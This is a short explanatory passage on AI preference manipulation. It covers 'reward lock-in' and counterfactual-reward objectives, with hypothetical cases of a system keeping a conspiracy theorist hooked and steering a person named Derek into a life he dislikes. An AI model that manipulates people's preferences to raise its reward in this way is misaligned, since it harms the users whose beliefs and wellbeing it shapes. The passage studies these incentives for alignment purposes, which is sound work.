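Initial reward can also trap someone in preferences that others would want them to escape. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the best plan is to keep showing him the content. If he somehow returned to his natural state, the system would change him back, even though in that state he would score the content at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because while he is influenced he would ask for more of it.

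The system could instead replan at each step using the person's latest preferences. An assistant that looks at least two steps ahead would encourage Derek to become a poet while he was ambitious, then let him give it up once he was unhappy. If his ambition returned when he stopped writing, the assistant would start encouraging him again. He would then spend every other step in a life he disliked, and his real-time reward would average −5.

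Everitt and colleagues also propose using the reward function that would have existed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar objective for people, which scores each step by the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing. This avoids some lock-in because it allows preferences to develop naturally. It doesn't help Derek, though, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the system would still make him a poet.
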